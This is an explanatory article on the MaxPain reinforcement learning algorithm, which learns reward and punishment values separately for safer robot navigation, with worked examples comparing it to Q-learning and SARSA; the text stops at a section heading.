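# The MaxPain algorithm: learning reward and punishment in parallel for safer robots

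## Background: one reward signal or two

MaxPain is a reinforcement learning algorithm for agents, chiefly robots, that have to reach a goal without coming to harm. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using numerical feedback on its actions. Most such programs receive a single number at each step that combines good and bad outcomes. MaxPain learns one set of predictions for reward and another for punishment, and combines them only when the agent has to choose an action. Whether the second set is worth adding depends partly on how an ordinary learner already handles bad outcomes.

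### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent observes a state, which for a wheeled robot might be the readings of its distance sensors, and takes an action, such as driving forward or turning. The environment then moves to a new state and supplies a reward, which is a number that may be positive, negative or zero. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy that yields as much reward as possible over the long run.

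"Over the long run" needs a definition, and the usual one is the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes near outcomes count for more than distant ones, and with γ below 1 it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Take γ = 0.9 and a robot that bumps into a wall on its first step (−1) and reaches its goal on the fourth (+1). The goal contributes 0.9³, about 0.73, while the collision counts in full, so the return is about −0.27.

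The return measures how well things went, but it doesn't show which action deserves the credit or blame. Seymour, in *Pain* (2019), gives the example of five actions in a row that end in pain, where it is unclear which one was the mistake. Many reinforcement learning methods solve this problem with predictions. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the discounted future reward the agent predicts from taking that action. After each step, the agent corrects one Q-value using the outcome it just received plus its prediction for the new state. Researchers call this correction a backup because it carries information from a later state to an earlier one. Over many trials, the effect of a goal or a collision spreads back, step by step, to the actions that led to it.

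### Q-learning and SARSA

The two classic backups differ in a single term. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The max term is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the expression in brackets is the prediction error, the target minus the old prediction. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update.

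SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan published in 1994, drops the max:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA is named for the five things its update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action it knows from now on, whereas SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, even if it is a mistake.

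Suppose a robot drives up to a wall and gets no reward for the move. There, the Q-values are −1 for driving into the wall, 0 for turning left onto empty floor and 0.5 for turning right towards the goal. With γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for the move towards the wall is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whatever the robot does next. The SARSA target is also 0.45 if the robot then turns right, but −0.9 if it drives into the wall.

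This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, because it learns the value of one way of behaving (always taking the best action) from data produced by another. SARSA is on-policy, because it evaluates the behaviour that generates the data. A standard teaching example shows how this distinction affects safety. An agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal. Each move earns a reward of −1, a step over the edge earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and one time in ten the agent picks its move at random. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and random moves repeatedly take the agent over it. SARSA finds a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the random moves gradually die out, both methods settle on the shortest path.

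### Exploration and softmax

An agent has to explore because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never find out whether its low estimates for the other actions were right. But exploring near a wall or a cliff is dangerous. The cliff example uses the simplest exploration scheme, ε-greedy, in which the agent ignores its Q-values with a small probability ε and picks an action at random.

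Softmax action selection is more discriminating, and the MaxPain family relies on it heavily. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, write their policies in this form:

π(a | s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, a′))

The left side is the probability of action a in state s, and the denominator sums over all available actions. Better actions get higher probabilities, and the parameter η controls how strongly the robot favours them. At η = 0 the robot in front of the wall chooses among its three actions at random, so it crashes a third of the time. At η = 1 it crashes about 12% of the time. At η = 5 it crashes 0.05% of the time and turns towards the goal 92% of the time.

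SARSA lowers the value of approaching the wall to the extent that the robot is still likely to hit it, so it becomes less cautious as the robot explores less. With the same figures, the SARSA target for approaching the wall, averaged over the robot's softmax choices, rises from about 0.14 at η = 1 to about 0.42 at η = 5, close to the 0.45 of Q-learning.

### One number for goals and collisions

Elfwing and Seymour observe that in robotics a single controller typically handles both success and failure, and engineers code punishments as negative rewards. A navigation robot might receive +1 for reaching its target, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and use one set of Q-values for all these outcomes. This approach is simple, and the theory of Q-learning applies unchanged.

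But a single sum does not show how much reward and punishment went into it. A Q-value near zero may belong to an action after which little happens, or to one that leads to both a goal and a crash of about equal weight. An engineer who later decides that collisions matter twice as much cannot calculate the new Q-values from the old ones. The robot has to learn again, because the old penalty is part of every prediction and affects the choice of best action on which each prediction depends.

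The max also discards information about the worse actions, and Elfwing and Seymour address this loss. Their premise is that learning best-case predictions, as Q-learning does, does not always produce the safest behaviour. In the example of the robot at the wall, the target of 0.45 comes entirely from the right turn, and it would still be 0.45 if the penalty for a collision were −100 instead of −1. As long as one good action is available in the next state, the Q-value of getting there does not reflect how bad the other actions are.

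The value of 0.45 is correct for a robot that will never again make a mistake, because the wall is harmless if the robot always turns in time. The same value becomes a problem while the robot is still exploring, or if something other than its value estimates sometimes determines its next move, and robots learn under those conditions. SARSA partly solves this problem with a single value function, which is one reason to be careful about claims that a second one is necessary.

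### The argument from neuroscience

The idea of a second value function came partly from biology. Brain imaging had suggested that people encode gains and losses differently. When volunteers learned that visual cues predicted simultaneous chances of winning and losing money, activity in the striatum, deep in the brain, tracked the prediction errors for both. The front of the striatum was relatively selective for gains and the back for losses, and studies of rodents had reported a similar gradient. However, *Dissociable responses to punishment in distinct striatal regions during reversal learning* describes a region reaching into the front, lower part of the striatum that responded to both unexpected reward and unexpected punishment, while regions further back responded only to unexpected reward. The tasks differed, but together the findings make it hard to assign reward to one brain area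 and punishment to another.

Seymour's own work on pain supplied a more specific idea. He sees pain as above all a control signal that steers behaviour away from harm, both now and later. A child who touches a hot stove benefits a little from pulling the hand back, and far more from avoiding the stove afterwards. In this model, pain serves as the (negative) reward in reinforcement learning, and the brain learns values for relief and for pain in parallel. Seymour suggests that relief values can approximate the best case, or "what to do", and pain values the worst case, or "what not to do". However, his review cites the MaxPain paper for the claim that this makes behaviour safer, so it is not independent support for the algorithm.

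Even a clean separation between reward and punishment in the brain would not settle whether a robot should learn them separately. Elfwing and Seymour allow that the separation may partly reflect a biological constraint, the difficulty of representing negative quantities, since a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. A computer stores negative numbers as easily as positive ones, so a robot does not need to copy a workaround. The neuroscience gives a reason to try two value functions, but calculation and experiment are needed to determine whether they help.

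### Earlier learners with more than one signal

Other algorithms separated reward from punishment before MaxPain. Okada, Yamakawa and Omori (2001) proposed a learner with a separate dimension for each in *Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*. In the Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan the same year, Okada and colleagues used two quantities, "interest" and "utility", to balance exploration against the use of what the agent already knew. On a real mobile robot, the method found a better path than a conventional actor-critic, which stores its action preferences separately from its evaluation of states. A further paper on the method, *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*, also gives a biological rationale, citing conditioning experiments on rats and monkeys and studies of people with brain damage. In 2013, Lowe and Ziemke proposed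 a meta-learning model. According to Wang and Uchibe, its prediction errors for reward and punishment update a structure of "hyper-actions" in a variant of SARSA.

Other researchers have split the reward for reasons unrelated to pain. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave each component of a reward its own value function. Each component usually depends on only a few features of the situation, so a neural network can learn its values more easily than the values of the total reward. Their method, HRA, achieved above-human performance on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

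HRA is the closest relative of MaxPain, and it shows what splitting the reward does by itself. As *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes it, each component in HRA has its own Q-learning backup, which takes the max over that component's Q-values alone. A later method called RD² uses the same next action for all the components, the one with the highest total. The feedback of the robot at the wall can be split into r⁺ = max(r, 0) and r⁻ = min(r, 0), as Wang and Uchibe (2026) do in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, so that at least one of the two is zero on any step. The punishment component then has Q-values of −1 for driving on and 0 for either turn. Under HRA its best next action is a turn, so the punishment target for approaching the wall is 0.9 × 0 = 0. RD² gives the same target, since the right turn has the highest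 total. In both methods, the max removes the collision from the prediction even though punishment has its own component.

MaxPain added a min to the pain update, so the pain value of an action builds on the worst next action instead of the best. Wang and Uchibe (2024) identify this as the difference between MaxPain and HRA, and in 2026 they credit it with propagating aversive signals more sharply. For the robot at the wall, the target becomes 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so approaching the wall gets a strongly negative pain value even though the robot could turn safely one step later.

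## The MaxPain algorithm step by step

MaxPain makes only a few changes to Q-learning. After each step, the agent splits the outcome into a reward part and a pain part and uses them to update two tables of Q-values. It then chooses actions using a weighted sum of the two tables. The abstract of *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* describes this as backing up worst-case predictions in parallel and then scaling both predictions in a "multi-attribute" policy, meaning one that considers more than one quality of an action. The equations below follow Wang and Uchibe's fuller 2024 account. Neither description includes a formula for combining the tables, so this section uses a weighted sum, the simplest formula that fits both.

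### Splitting the outcome

The agent splits each reward r in the same way as in the example of the robot at the wall:

r⁺ = max(r, 0)

r⁻ = min(r, 0)

The algorithm splits the total reward for each step, so it cannot separate a gain and a loss that arrive together. In *A Story of Two Streams*, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019) tested several learners on a psychological card game where this happens often. Every card from one of the decks wins 100, and half of them also carry a loss of between 150 and 350. A win of 100 with a loss of 150 comes to −50, which the formulas above would record as pain of −50 and no reward. Lin and colleagues gave their own two-stream learners the win and the loss as separate numbers. A MaxPain agent could also use separate numbers if the environment supplied them. A navigation robot seldom needs them, because it rarely reaches its goal and hits a wall on the same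 step.

Engineers often give the agent a small penalty for every move so that it hurries, as in the cliff example, where each move earned −1. MaxPain would count that penalty as pain, so its pain values would mix the length of a path with its dangers. Wang and Uchibe avoid this problem by giving ordinary steps a reward of zero. In the grid worlds of their 2026 paper, reaching the goal earns +1 and a collision earns −0.1, while their simulated robot receives +5 and −0.5.

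### Two updates from one experience

The reward value Q⁺ has the same update as Q-learning, except that it uses only the reward part of the outcome:

Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α [r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)]

The pain value Q⁻ uses the pain part, and a min replaces the max:

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α [r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]

If s′ ends the episode, there is no next action, so the targets are r⁺ and r⁻. Both updates use the same step, so the second table requires more memory and computation but no extra driving. Both are also off-policy, so the agent can learn the worst case without seeking it out, provided it tries each action often enough.

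If the pain table starts at zero, the min over the next actions stays at zero until the agent first runs into something painful, and until then the agent is no more careful than one using Q-learning. How quickly it learns after that depends on the step size. With α = 1, one fall into a pit sets the pain value of that action to its full −1, and the next arrival at the edge passes −0.9 back to the move that led there. With α = 0.1, the first fall sets the pain value to only −0.1, and it takes ten falls to reach about −0.65. Taking a safe action at the edge later doesn't erase what the agent has learned, because it updates only the pain value of the safe action. The min at the edge is still the pain value of falling into the pit.

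The two tables can have different step sizes and discount factors. In 2024, Wang and Uchibe used discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain in two of their simulated mazes. Over 20 steps, the reward for reaching a goal keeps 82% of its value, while the pain of a collision keeps only 12%. A distant goal can therefore still guide the robot, but only nearby walls have much effect on its pain values.

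According to Wang and Uchibe, Elfwing and Seymour tried the two-table scheme with SARSA as well as Q-learning. In a SARSA version, the reward update can use the agent's actual next action instead of the max, but the pain update cannot do this without giving up the worst case. If both updates used the actual next action, with the same step size and discount, the two tables would always add up to the ordinary SARSA value. With equal weights, the agent would then rank its actions exactly as SARSA does, so the second table would make no difference.

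### The sign of the pain value

Wang and Uchibe report that the 2017 algorithm combined Q⁺ with the negated pain value, −Q⁻. If pain values are negative, as they are in the equations above, adding −Q⁻ to Q⁺ would make painful actions attractive. The original paper therefore probably counted pain as a positive number and subtracted it. Its pain update would then take a max, which would also explain the name MaxPain. This max is equivalent to the min used here, because if P = −Q⁻, the action with the largest P is the one with the lowest Q⁻. The agent makes the same choices under either convention.

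### Choosing an action

The agent combines the tables in a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w Q⁺(s, a) + (1 − w) Q⁻(s, a)

The mixing weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the agent ignores pain, and at w = 0 it ignores reward. It then treats the combined values like any other Q-values, so it can pick the highest, use softmax or explore with ε-greedy. (Deep MaxPain, the later neural-network version, mixes two policies instead of two values.) The whole procedure, in its Q-learning form, is:

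```
set Q+(s, a) = 0 and Q-(s, a) = 0 for all states and actions
for each episode:
    observe the first state s
    repeat until the episode ends:
        for each action a:
            Q(s, a) = w * Q+(s, a) + (1 - w) * Q-(s, a)
        choose an action a using the values Q(s, .)
        take a; observe the reward r and the next state s'
        r+ = max(r, 0)
        r- = min(r, 0)
        if s' ends the episode:
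            target+ = r+
            target- = r-
        else:
            target+ = r+ + gamma * max Q+(s', .)
            target- = r- + gamma * min Q-(s', .)
        Q+(s, a) = Q+(s, a) + alpha * (target+ - Q+(s, a))
        Q-(s, a) = Q-(s, a) + alpha * (target- - Q-(s, a))
        s = s'
```

Neither target includes the combined value Q, so an engineer can change how much collisions matter after training, which a single table does not allow. Doubling all the penalties would double every pain value and leave the reward values unchanged, so the engineer can make collisions count twice as much by doubling every number in the pain table. Changing the weight from w = 1/2 to w = 1/3 has the same effect, because it makes pain count twice as much relative to reward. The shortcut assumes that the robot has already learned both tables well, including in places it seldom visited under the old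 weight.

### Two routes to a goal

A small example shows how the min changes behaviour. An agent starts at A and can take a short route or a long one. The short route leads to B, where one action reaches the goal (+1) and another drops the agent into a pit (−1). Both outcomes end the episode. The long route has no hazards or further choices, and it reaches the goal one step later than the short route. All other steps earn zero, and the discount is 0.9.

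At B, the action that reaches the goal has a reward value of 1 and a pain value of 0. The action that leads into the pit has a reward value of 0 and a pain value of −1. One step back, at A, the short route gets a reward value of 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9 and a pain value of 0.9 × min(0, −1) = −0.9. The long route has a reward value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a pain value of 0.

| Choice | Q-learning | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | MaxPain, w = 0.5 |
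|---|---|---|---|---|
| At B: goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At B: pit | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| At A: short route | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| At A: long route | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |

Q-learning takes the short route, which it values at 0.9, over the long route, at 0.81. MaxPain with equal weights takes the long route because it values that route at 0.405 and the short one at 0. At B, both algorithms prefer the goal to the pit, and MaxPain does so at every value of w. MaxPain therefore avoids the short route because it could step into the pit at B, even though it would not choose to.

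The weight w determines how much reward is needed to outweigh that pain. The short route scores 0.9w − 0.9(1 − w), or 1.8w − 0.9, and the long route scores 0.81w. The short route scores higher when 0.99w is greater than 0.9, so w has to exceed about 0.91. Even at w = 0.9, with nine times as much weight on reward as on pain, the long route scores higher, by 0.729 to 0.72. The short route is only a little quicker, so a small weight on pain is enough to make the long route score higher.

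This threshold depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for the pit is only −0.1, the two routes tie at w = 0.5. In Wang and Uchibe's tasks, the collision penalty is likewise a tenth of the goal reward. If the pit's penalty is −10, the threshold rises to 0.99. A value of w that suits one task may therefore make a robot reckless or timid in another task with different rewards and penalties.

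The weights also shrink the combined values, which makes an agent that uses softmax choose more randomly. At w = 0.5, the gap between goal and pit at B is 1, compared with 2 for Q-learning. Suppose both agents have finished learning and choose by softmax with η = 5. The Q-learning agent takes the short route on 61% of its trips but picks the pit on one in 22,000 visits to B, so it falls about once in 36,000 trips. The MaxPain agent takes the short route on 12% of its trips but picks the pit on one in 149 visits to B, so it falls about once in 1,300 trips, even though its preferences are safer. Doubling η to 10 compensates for the smaller gap at B, and the MaxPain agent then falls about once in 1.3 million trips. Any test of MaxPain against Q-learning therefore has to match the randomness of the two agents, or it may measure that difference instead of the difference in their preferences.

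### A different account of the backup

Lin and colleagues describe the 2017 algorithm differently. In their account, MaxPain is not fully split, because it uses a common Q-value to find the best and worst next actions. Their own method, Split Q-learning, keeps the two streams entirely separate and takes the max in both, as HRA does, so its standard form would choose the short route in the two-route problem.

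On the most natural reading, each update uses the combined value Q to choose the next action, then backs up that action's value from the table being updated. The two-route numbers stay the same, because at B the goal has the highest combined value and the pit the lowest. The versions differ when the most painful action also has the highest combined value. Suppose one action has a reward value of 1 and a pain value of −0.6, and the only other action has a reward value of 0 and a pain value of −0.3. With equal weights, their combined values are 0.2 and −0.15. A separate pain update backs up −0.6, the lowest pain value. An update based on the combined value backs up −0.3, because the second action has the lower combined value. Pain values would then depend on w, and an engineer could no longer rescale the pain table after training.

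The abstract of the 2017 paper suggests that the updates are separate, since it describes learning "what to do" and "what not to do" independently. Wang and Uchibe's account also suggests this, since it applies the min to the punishment module. Lin and colleagues found that MaxPain behaved differently from Split Q-learning in their tests and took this as confirmation of their description, but using a min instead of a max in the pain update could alone explain the difference.

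### SARSA on the same two routes

SARSA can also learn to take the long route, using a single table. Suppose exploration makes the agent slip into the pit at B with probability p, and it reaches the goal otherwise. Averaged over many visits, the value of B is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1), or 1 − 2p. The short route is then worth 0.9(1 − 2p), and the long route is still worth 0.81. SARSA learns the long route when 1 − 2p is less than 0.9, that is, when p is above 5%. Expected SARSA, which Wang and Uchibe describe as taking an expectation over a policy in place of the max, computes this average directly and has the same threshold. Under ε-greedy exploration, only half of the random choices at B lead to the pit, so a slip rate of 5% corresponds to ε = 0.1.

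A worse pit makes SARSA more cautious as well:

| Reward for falling into the pit | MaxPain goes long when w is below | SARSA goes long when the slip rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 9.1% |
| −1 | 0.91 | 5.0% |
| −10 | 0.99 | 0.9% |

Q-learning takes the short route in all three cases. SARSA switches to the long route at the slip rate where that route starts to earn more on average, so its thresholds are break-even points, unlike MaxPain's. With a penalty of −1, an agent that slips 3% of the time averages 0.846 on the short route and 0.81 on the long one. At a slip rate of 10%, the short route's average falls to 0.72 and the long route's stays at 0.81.

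MaxPain's equations don't include a slip rate. With equal weights and a penalty of −1, it takes the long route whether the agent slips on one visit in ten or never. If exploration falls to zero, SARSA returns to the short route, while MaxPain stays on the long one and collects 0.81 per trip instead of 0.9.

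## What the worst-case backup computes

The MaxPain agent in the two-route example keeps to the long route even if it never slips, because its final pain values do not depend on how it behaves. They are the values of a policy that seeks out as much pain as possible.

### Q-learning for a pain-seeker

This is easier to see if pain counts as a positive number, with P = −Q⁻ for the pain value and p = −r⁻ for the pain on a single step. The pain update then becomes

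P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [p + γ max P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning update with pain in place of reward. Q-learning converges to the value of the policy that collects the most discounted reward, so P converges to the value of the policy that collects the most discounted pain. Wang and Uchibe (2026) define the punishment side's policy this way and call it pain-seeking. The MaxPain agent learns the values of this policy but prefers the actions with the lowest values, which is why the papers call the resulting pain-avoiding policy "flipped".

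The pain value of an action is therefore the average discounted pain that would follow if the agent took that action now and then made the choices that hurt it most. The agent may receive less pain than this, depending on its actual later choices, which the pain table does not account for. In the two-route example, the short route has a pain value of −0.9, but an agent that always picks the goal at B receives no pain.

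On this reading, a pain value of zero guarantees that no later mistake can lead to harm. A negative value is only a lower bound on the average outcome, and most ways of behaving do better.

The same reasoning shows that MaxPain is pessimistic by construction. With equal discount factors, Q⁺ + Q⁻ never exceeds the Q-value that ordinary Q-learning finds. The policy that collects the most reward and ignores pain has a total value of Q⁺ plus whatever pain it meets. That pain cannot be worse than Q⁻, so the total is at least Q⁺ + Q⁻, and Q-learning's value is at least as high because it finds the best total of any policy. For the short route, the sum is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while Q-learning gives 0.9. The sum is lower because it combines the best future with the worst one, although no single trip can include both, since at B the agent either reaches the goal or falls into the pit.

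### Bad choices and bad luck

An action can lead to a bad outcome through chance or through the agent's poor choices afterwards. *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* summarises a framework by Szepesvári and Littman (1996) that uses a separate operation for each in the backup, one over the possible effects of an action and the other over the agent's choice among actions. Q-learning averages over the effects and takes the max over the choices. MaxPain's pain update keeps the average but replaces the max with a min.

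Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the other operation. His algorithm, Q̂-learning, finds policies that minimise the worst-case total discounted cost, so it assumes the worst outcome of each action but still has the agent choose the best action.

Suppose a robot can drive onto a ramp or a ledge. On the ramp it has only one action, which carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall costing −1. On the ledge it can drive safely on or drive off the edge, which always costs −1. With γ = 0.9, the three kinds of backup give these values for the move that takes the robot there:

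| Backup for pain | Move onto the ramp | Move onto the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice, average luck (Q-learning) | −0.09 | 0 |
| Worst choice, average luck (MaxPain) | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| Best choice, worst luck (Heger) | −0.9 | 0 |

A robot that steers reliably can be harmed only on the ramp, but MaxPain rates the ledge ten times worse than the ramp. The "worst-case predictions" in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* are therefore predictions of what happens if the agent chooses the worst actions. They give no extra protection against rare accidents that the agent cannot control.

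The min also doesn't reflect how many of the available actions are dangerous. A state with one harmful action out of five gets the same pain value as a state with four if their worst actions are equally bad. A random mistake is four times as likely to hurt the robot in the second state.

### Convergence, and how avoidance gets in the way

The pain values have a single correct solution. According to *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, this holds when the discount factor is below 1 and neither operation in the backup magnifies differences. The min meets this condition, because if no number in a list changes by more than 0.1, the minimum cannot change by more than 0.1 either. *Q-learning in Generalized MDPs* adds that the step-by-step updates converge to the solution if the step sizes and the order of the updates meet certain conditions. In practice, the hardest condition to meet is that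 the agent must keep trying every action in every state.

A MaxPain agent tends to break this condition, because the more pain it learns to predict for an action, the less often it takes that action. Suppose an agent visits B repeatedly. It has already learned the reward values, its pain table starts at zero, and it uses equal weights, a step size of 0.1 and softmax with η = 5. It picks the pit on about one visit in 13 at first, but on only one in 57 after nine falls. It needs about 335 visits on average to collect its first ten falls, compared with 20 for an agent choosing at random. Those ten falls bring the pain value to −0.65.

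If the pain table starts at zero and the environment is deterministic, an undertrained table understates danger, because each pain value only decreases towards its final level and never passes it. This error matters little in places the agent no longer visits. It matters most if an engineer later raises w or moves the goal, since the agent may then go to places where its pain values are still close to zero.

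Wang and Uchibe identified this conflict in 2024. Their agent acts partly to avoid pain, but learning the pain values requires experience of the most painful actions, and they argue that this gap prevents Q⁻ from converging. They compare the problem to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program has to learn from data that someone else collected. Their 2026 paper reports that the pain-avoiding side often dominates data collection, which leaves too few samples for learning the pain values. To fix this, they give each side its own replay buffer (a store of past experience). They introduced this method in a neural-network version in 2024 and tested it with value tables in a grid world in 2026.

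### The value of a wall in a U-shaped maze

To see what the min computes without this complication, Wang and Uchibe calculated the final values directly with Q-value iteration. This method uses a known model of the environment and applies the backup to every state and action repeatedly until the values stop changing. It involves no exploration, so avoidance cannot distort the result.

The environment was a 9 by 9 grid with an inner wall that made the free space U-shaped. The agent could move in four directions or stop. Hitting a wall gave a reward of −0.1, and everything else, including reaching the goal, gave zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the min produced three zones. Cells along the walls had a value of −1, cells a little further away had −0.9, and the safest cells had −0.81. The max gave 0 everywhere.

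All three numbers follow from the backup. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is and can hit the wall again on the next step. If v is the worst-case value of a cell beside a wall, then

v = −0.1 + 0.9v

which gives v = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. One cell further out, the worst the agent can do is to move to the wall and then start hitting it, which gives 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. From two cells out, the value is 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81.

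The −1 is ten times the collision penalty because it is the discounted total of hitting the wall forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be −10. The pit in the two-route example had no such effect because a fall ended the episode. At a discount factor of 0.9, the pain value beside a wall is as large in magnitude as the value of a goal one step away, even when the collision penalty is only a tenth of the goal reward, as in Wang and Uchibe's 2026 grid worlds.

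With the max, every cell has a value of 0 because the agent can always do something harmless, such as stopping. This is a correct prediction for an agent that behaves well, but it contains no warning at a distance. The values of individual actions show the difference:

| Action | Beside a wall, min | Beside a wall, max | One cell out, min | One cell out, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the wall | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
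| Stop | −0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Move away from the wall | −0.81 | 0 | −0.729 | 0 |

Beside a wall, hitting it scores 0.1 less than stopping in both the max and min tables. The min table also ranks moving away above stopping, and stopping above moving closer, before the wall is within reach. With the max table, an agent one cell out has no reason to prefer any direction.

Wang and Uchibe found the same contrast in the policies. For each table, they took the highest-valued and the lowest-valued action in each cell. Under either operator, the agent avoided pain when it chose the highest-valued action and sought pain when it chose the lowest. But the min produced far-sighted behaviour, while the max affected the agent only when it was one step from a collision.

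Their 2026 paper repeats the exercise with a second, separately trained agent that earns +1 at the goal. The goal-seeker's values rise steadily towards the goal and lead it along shortcuts. The pain values are low around the obstacles, and these low zones act as safety margins.

### A chain of 21 cells

Wang and Uchibe showed how far the warning spreads in a simpler environment, a row of 21 cells with a reward of −0.1 at each end. The agent could move left, move right or stop, and no cell ended the episode.

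If the agent receives the penalty on every step that starts at an end, and the discount factor is 0.9, the worst-case value at an end is again −1. A cell d steps from the nearer end has a value of −0.9ᵈ, so the middle cell, ten steps from both ends, has a value of about −0.35. Under the same assumptions, the max gives −0.1 at the two ends and 0 in the other 19 cells.

Wang and Uchibe also tried smoother operators between the max and the min. The closer the operator came to the hard min, the more steeply the values changed between the ends and the middle. With the smoother forms of the max, some warning spread inwards, but mainly to the cells near the ends, so a pure max is the extreme case.

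### When the agent freezes

The slope that keeps an agent away from walls can also keep it away from its goal. Suppose we remove the long, safe route from the two-route example, so that at A the agent can only go to B or stop, which leaves it at A with no reward. The pit now gives a reward of −2. As before, the agent can reach the goal from B without risk if it picks the right action.

Going to B has a reward value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a pain value of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. After stopping, the agent is still at A, where going is both the most rewarding action and the most painful one. Both backups therefore build on going, and stopping gets 0.9 times its value in each table:

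| Choice at A | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | Combined, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.45 |
| Stop | 0.81 | −1.62 | −0.405 |

The agent stops at A. The values are the same on the next step, so an agent that always picks the highest combined value stops again and never leaves. If it started at B, it would go straight to the goal, because the goal scores 0.5 from there and the pit scores −1.

Stopping scores higher only because it delays the pain by a step. Its pain value of −1.62 is the value for an agent that stops once, then goes to B and jumps into the pit. The MaxPain agent never goes to B, because it makes the same comparison at every step and stops each time. A Q-learning agent would go at once. A SARSA agent would also learn to go, unless it picked the pit on more than a third of its visits to B, because the trip would then lose reward on average.

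When the discount factors are equal, stopping is worth 0.9 times as much as going. The agent therefore freezes exactly when the combined value of going is negative, because stopping then scores higher. If the pit is worth −c, this happens when w is below c / (1 + c).

The maze calculation shows that an agent can stop even without a severe hazard. This example uses the rewards from the 2026 grid worlds, +1 for the goal and −0.1 for a collision, with equal weights and both discount factors at 0.9. An agent stands in one of the safest cells, valued at −0.81, and its only way forward leads closer to a wall. If the goal is four moves away, going forward scores 0.5 × (0.729 − 0.81) = −0.0405, while stopping scores 0.9 times that, about −0.036, so the agent stays where it is. It would set off only if the goal were fewer than three moves away. The agent can therefore get stuck on the way from open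 space into a narrow passage, but it keeps moving along a corridor where every cell touches a wall, because there going forward and stopping have the same pain value and going forward has the higher reward value.

Wang and Uchibe also describe the min as over-cautious, saying it often favours the safest states too strongly. When they ran a learning agent in the U-shaped maze with collisions as its only feedback, it eventually settled in two safe cells. That was sensible because the task had no reward for reaching the goal, but the same pull toward safe cells is present when there is a reward.

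### What loosens the freeze

Random action choice helps a great deal because the scores for going and stopping differ by only 0.045. An agent that uses softmax with η = 5 chooses to go on 44% of its steps and leaves A after stopping about 1.25 times on average. At B, it then picks the pit only once in about 1,800 visits. With η = 100 it chooses to go on one step in 91, and as η rises further it stops moving altogether. Randomness therefore gets a frozen MaxPain agent moving, although it makes SARSA more cautious. If an engineer removes the randomness after training to make the robot safer, the robot may no longer reach its goal.

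A larger w also works, and it need not cost the agent its caution. For a pit of −2, the agent goes to B when w is above 0.67. If the long route is available, the agent takes it whenever w is below about 0.95. Any weight between the two gives sensible behaviour in both situations, since the agent takes the detour if there is one and accepts the risk if there is not. The range moves with the penalty:

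| Reward for falling into the pit | Without a detour, goes when w is above | With a detour, takes it when w is below |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| −2 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| −10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

No single weight falls within the ranges for both the mildest and the most severe pit.

Giving pain a shorter horizon than reward, as Wang and Uchibe did for their simulated robots, makes the agent more likely to freeze near the hazard. With their discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain, waiting one step reduces the reward value by only 1% but the pain value by 10%. For a pit of −2, w then has to exceed about 0.95 before the agent will go from A to B, compared with 0.67 when both factors are 0.9.

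The benefit appears further away. Suppose a corridor leads to B, and the agent can go forward or stop in each cell. If n is the number of steps to B, the agent goes forward when

w × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ > (1 − w) × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ

At w = 0.5, this holds when n is 32 or more, so an agent that starts 40 steps from B walks nine steps and stops 31 steps from B. With both factors at 0.9 and the same weight, it would not move.

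Shortening the pain horizon much further eventually gets the agent to move. If the discount factor for reward is 0.9 and w is 0.5, the agent at A goes to B once the discount factor for pain drops below about 0.05, but by then the pain table hardly covers anything beyond the next step, so it no longer provides the early warning that the min was meant to give. Lengthening the horizon also works. With a pain factor above about 0.95, postponing the pain by one step gains so little that the agent goes to B, and the table still reflects hazards many steps away.

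## Evidence from grid worlds and the mountain car

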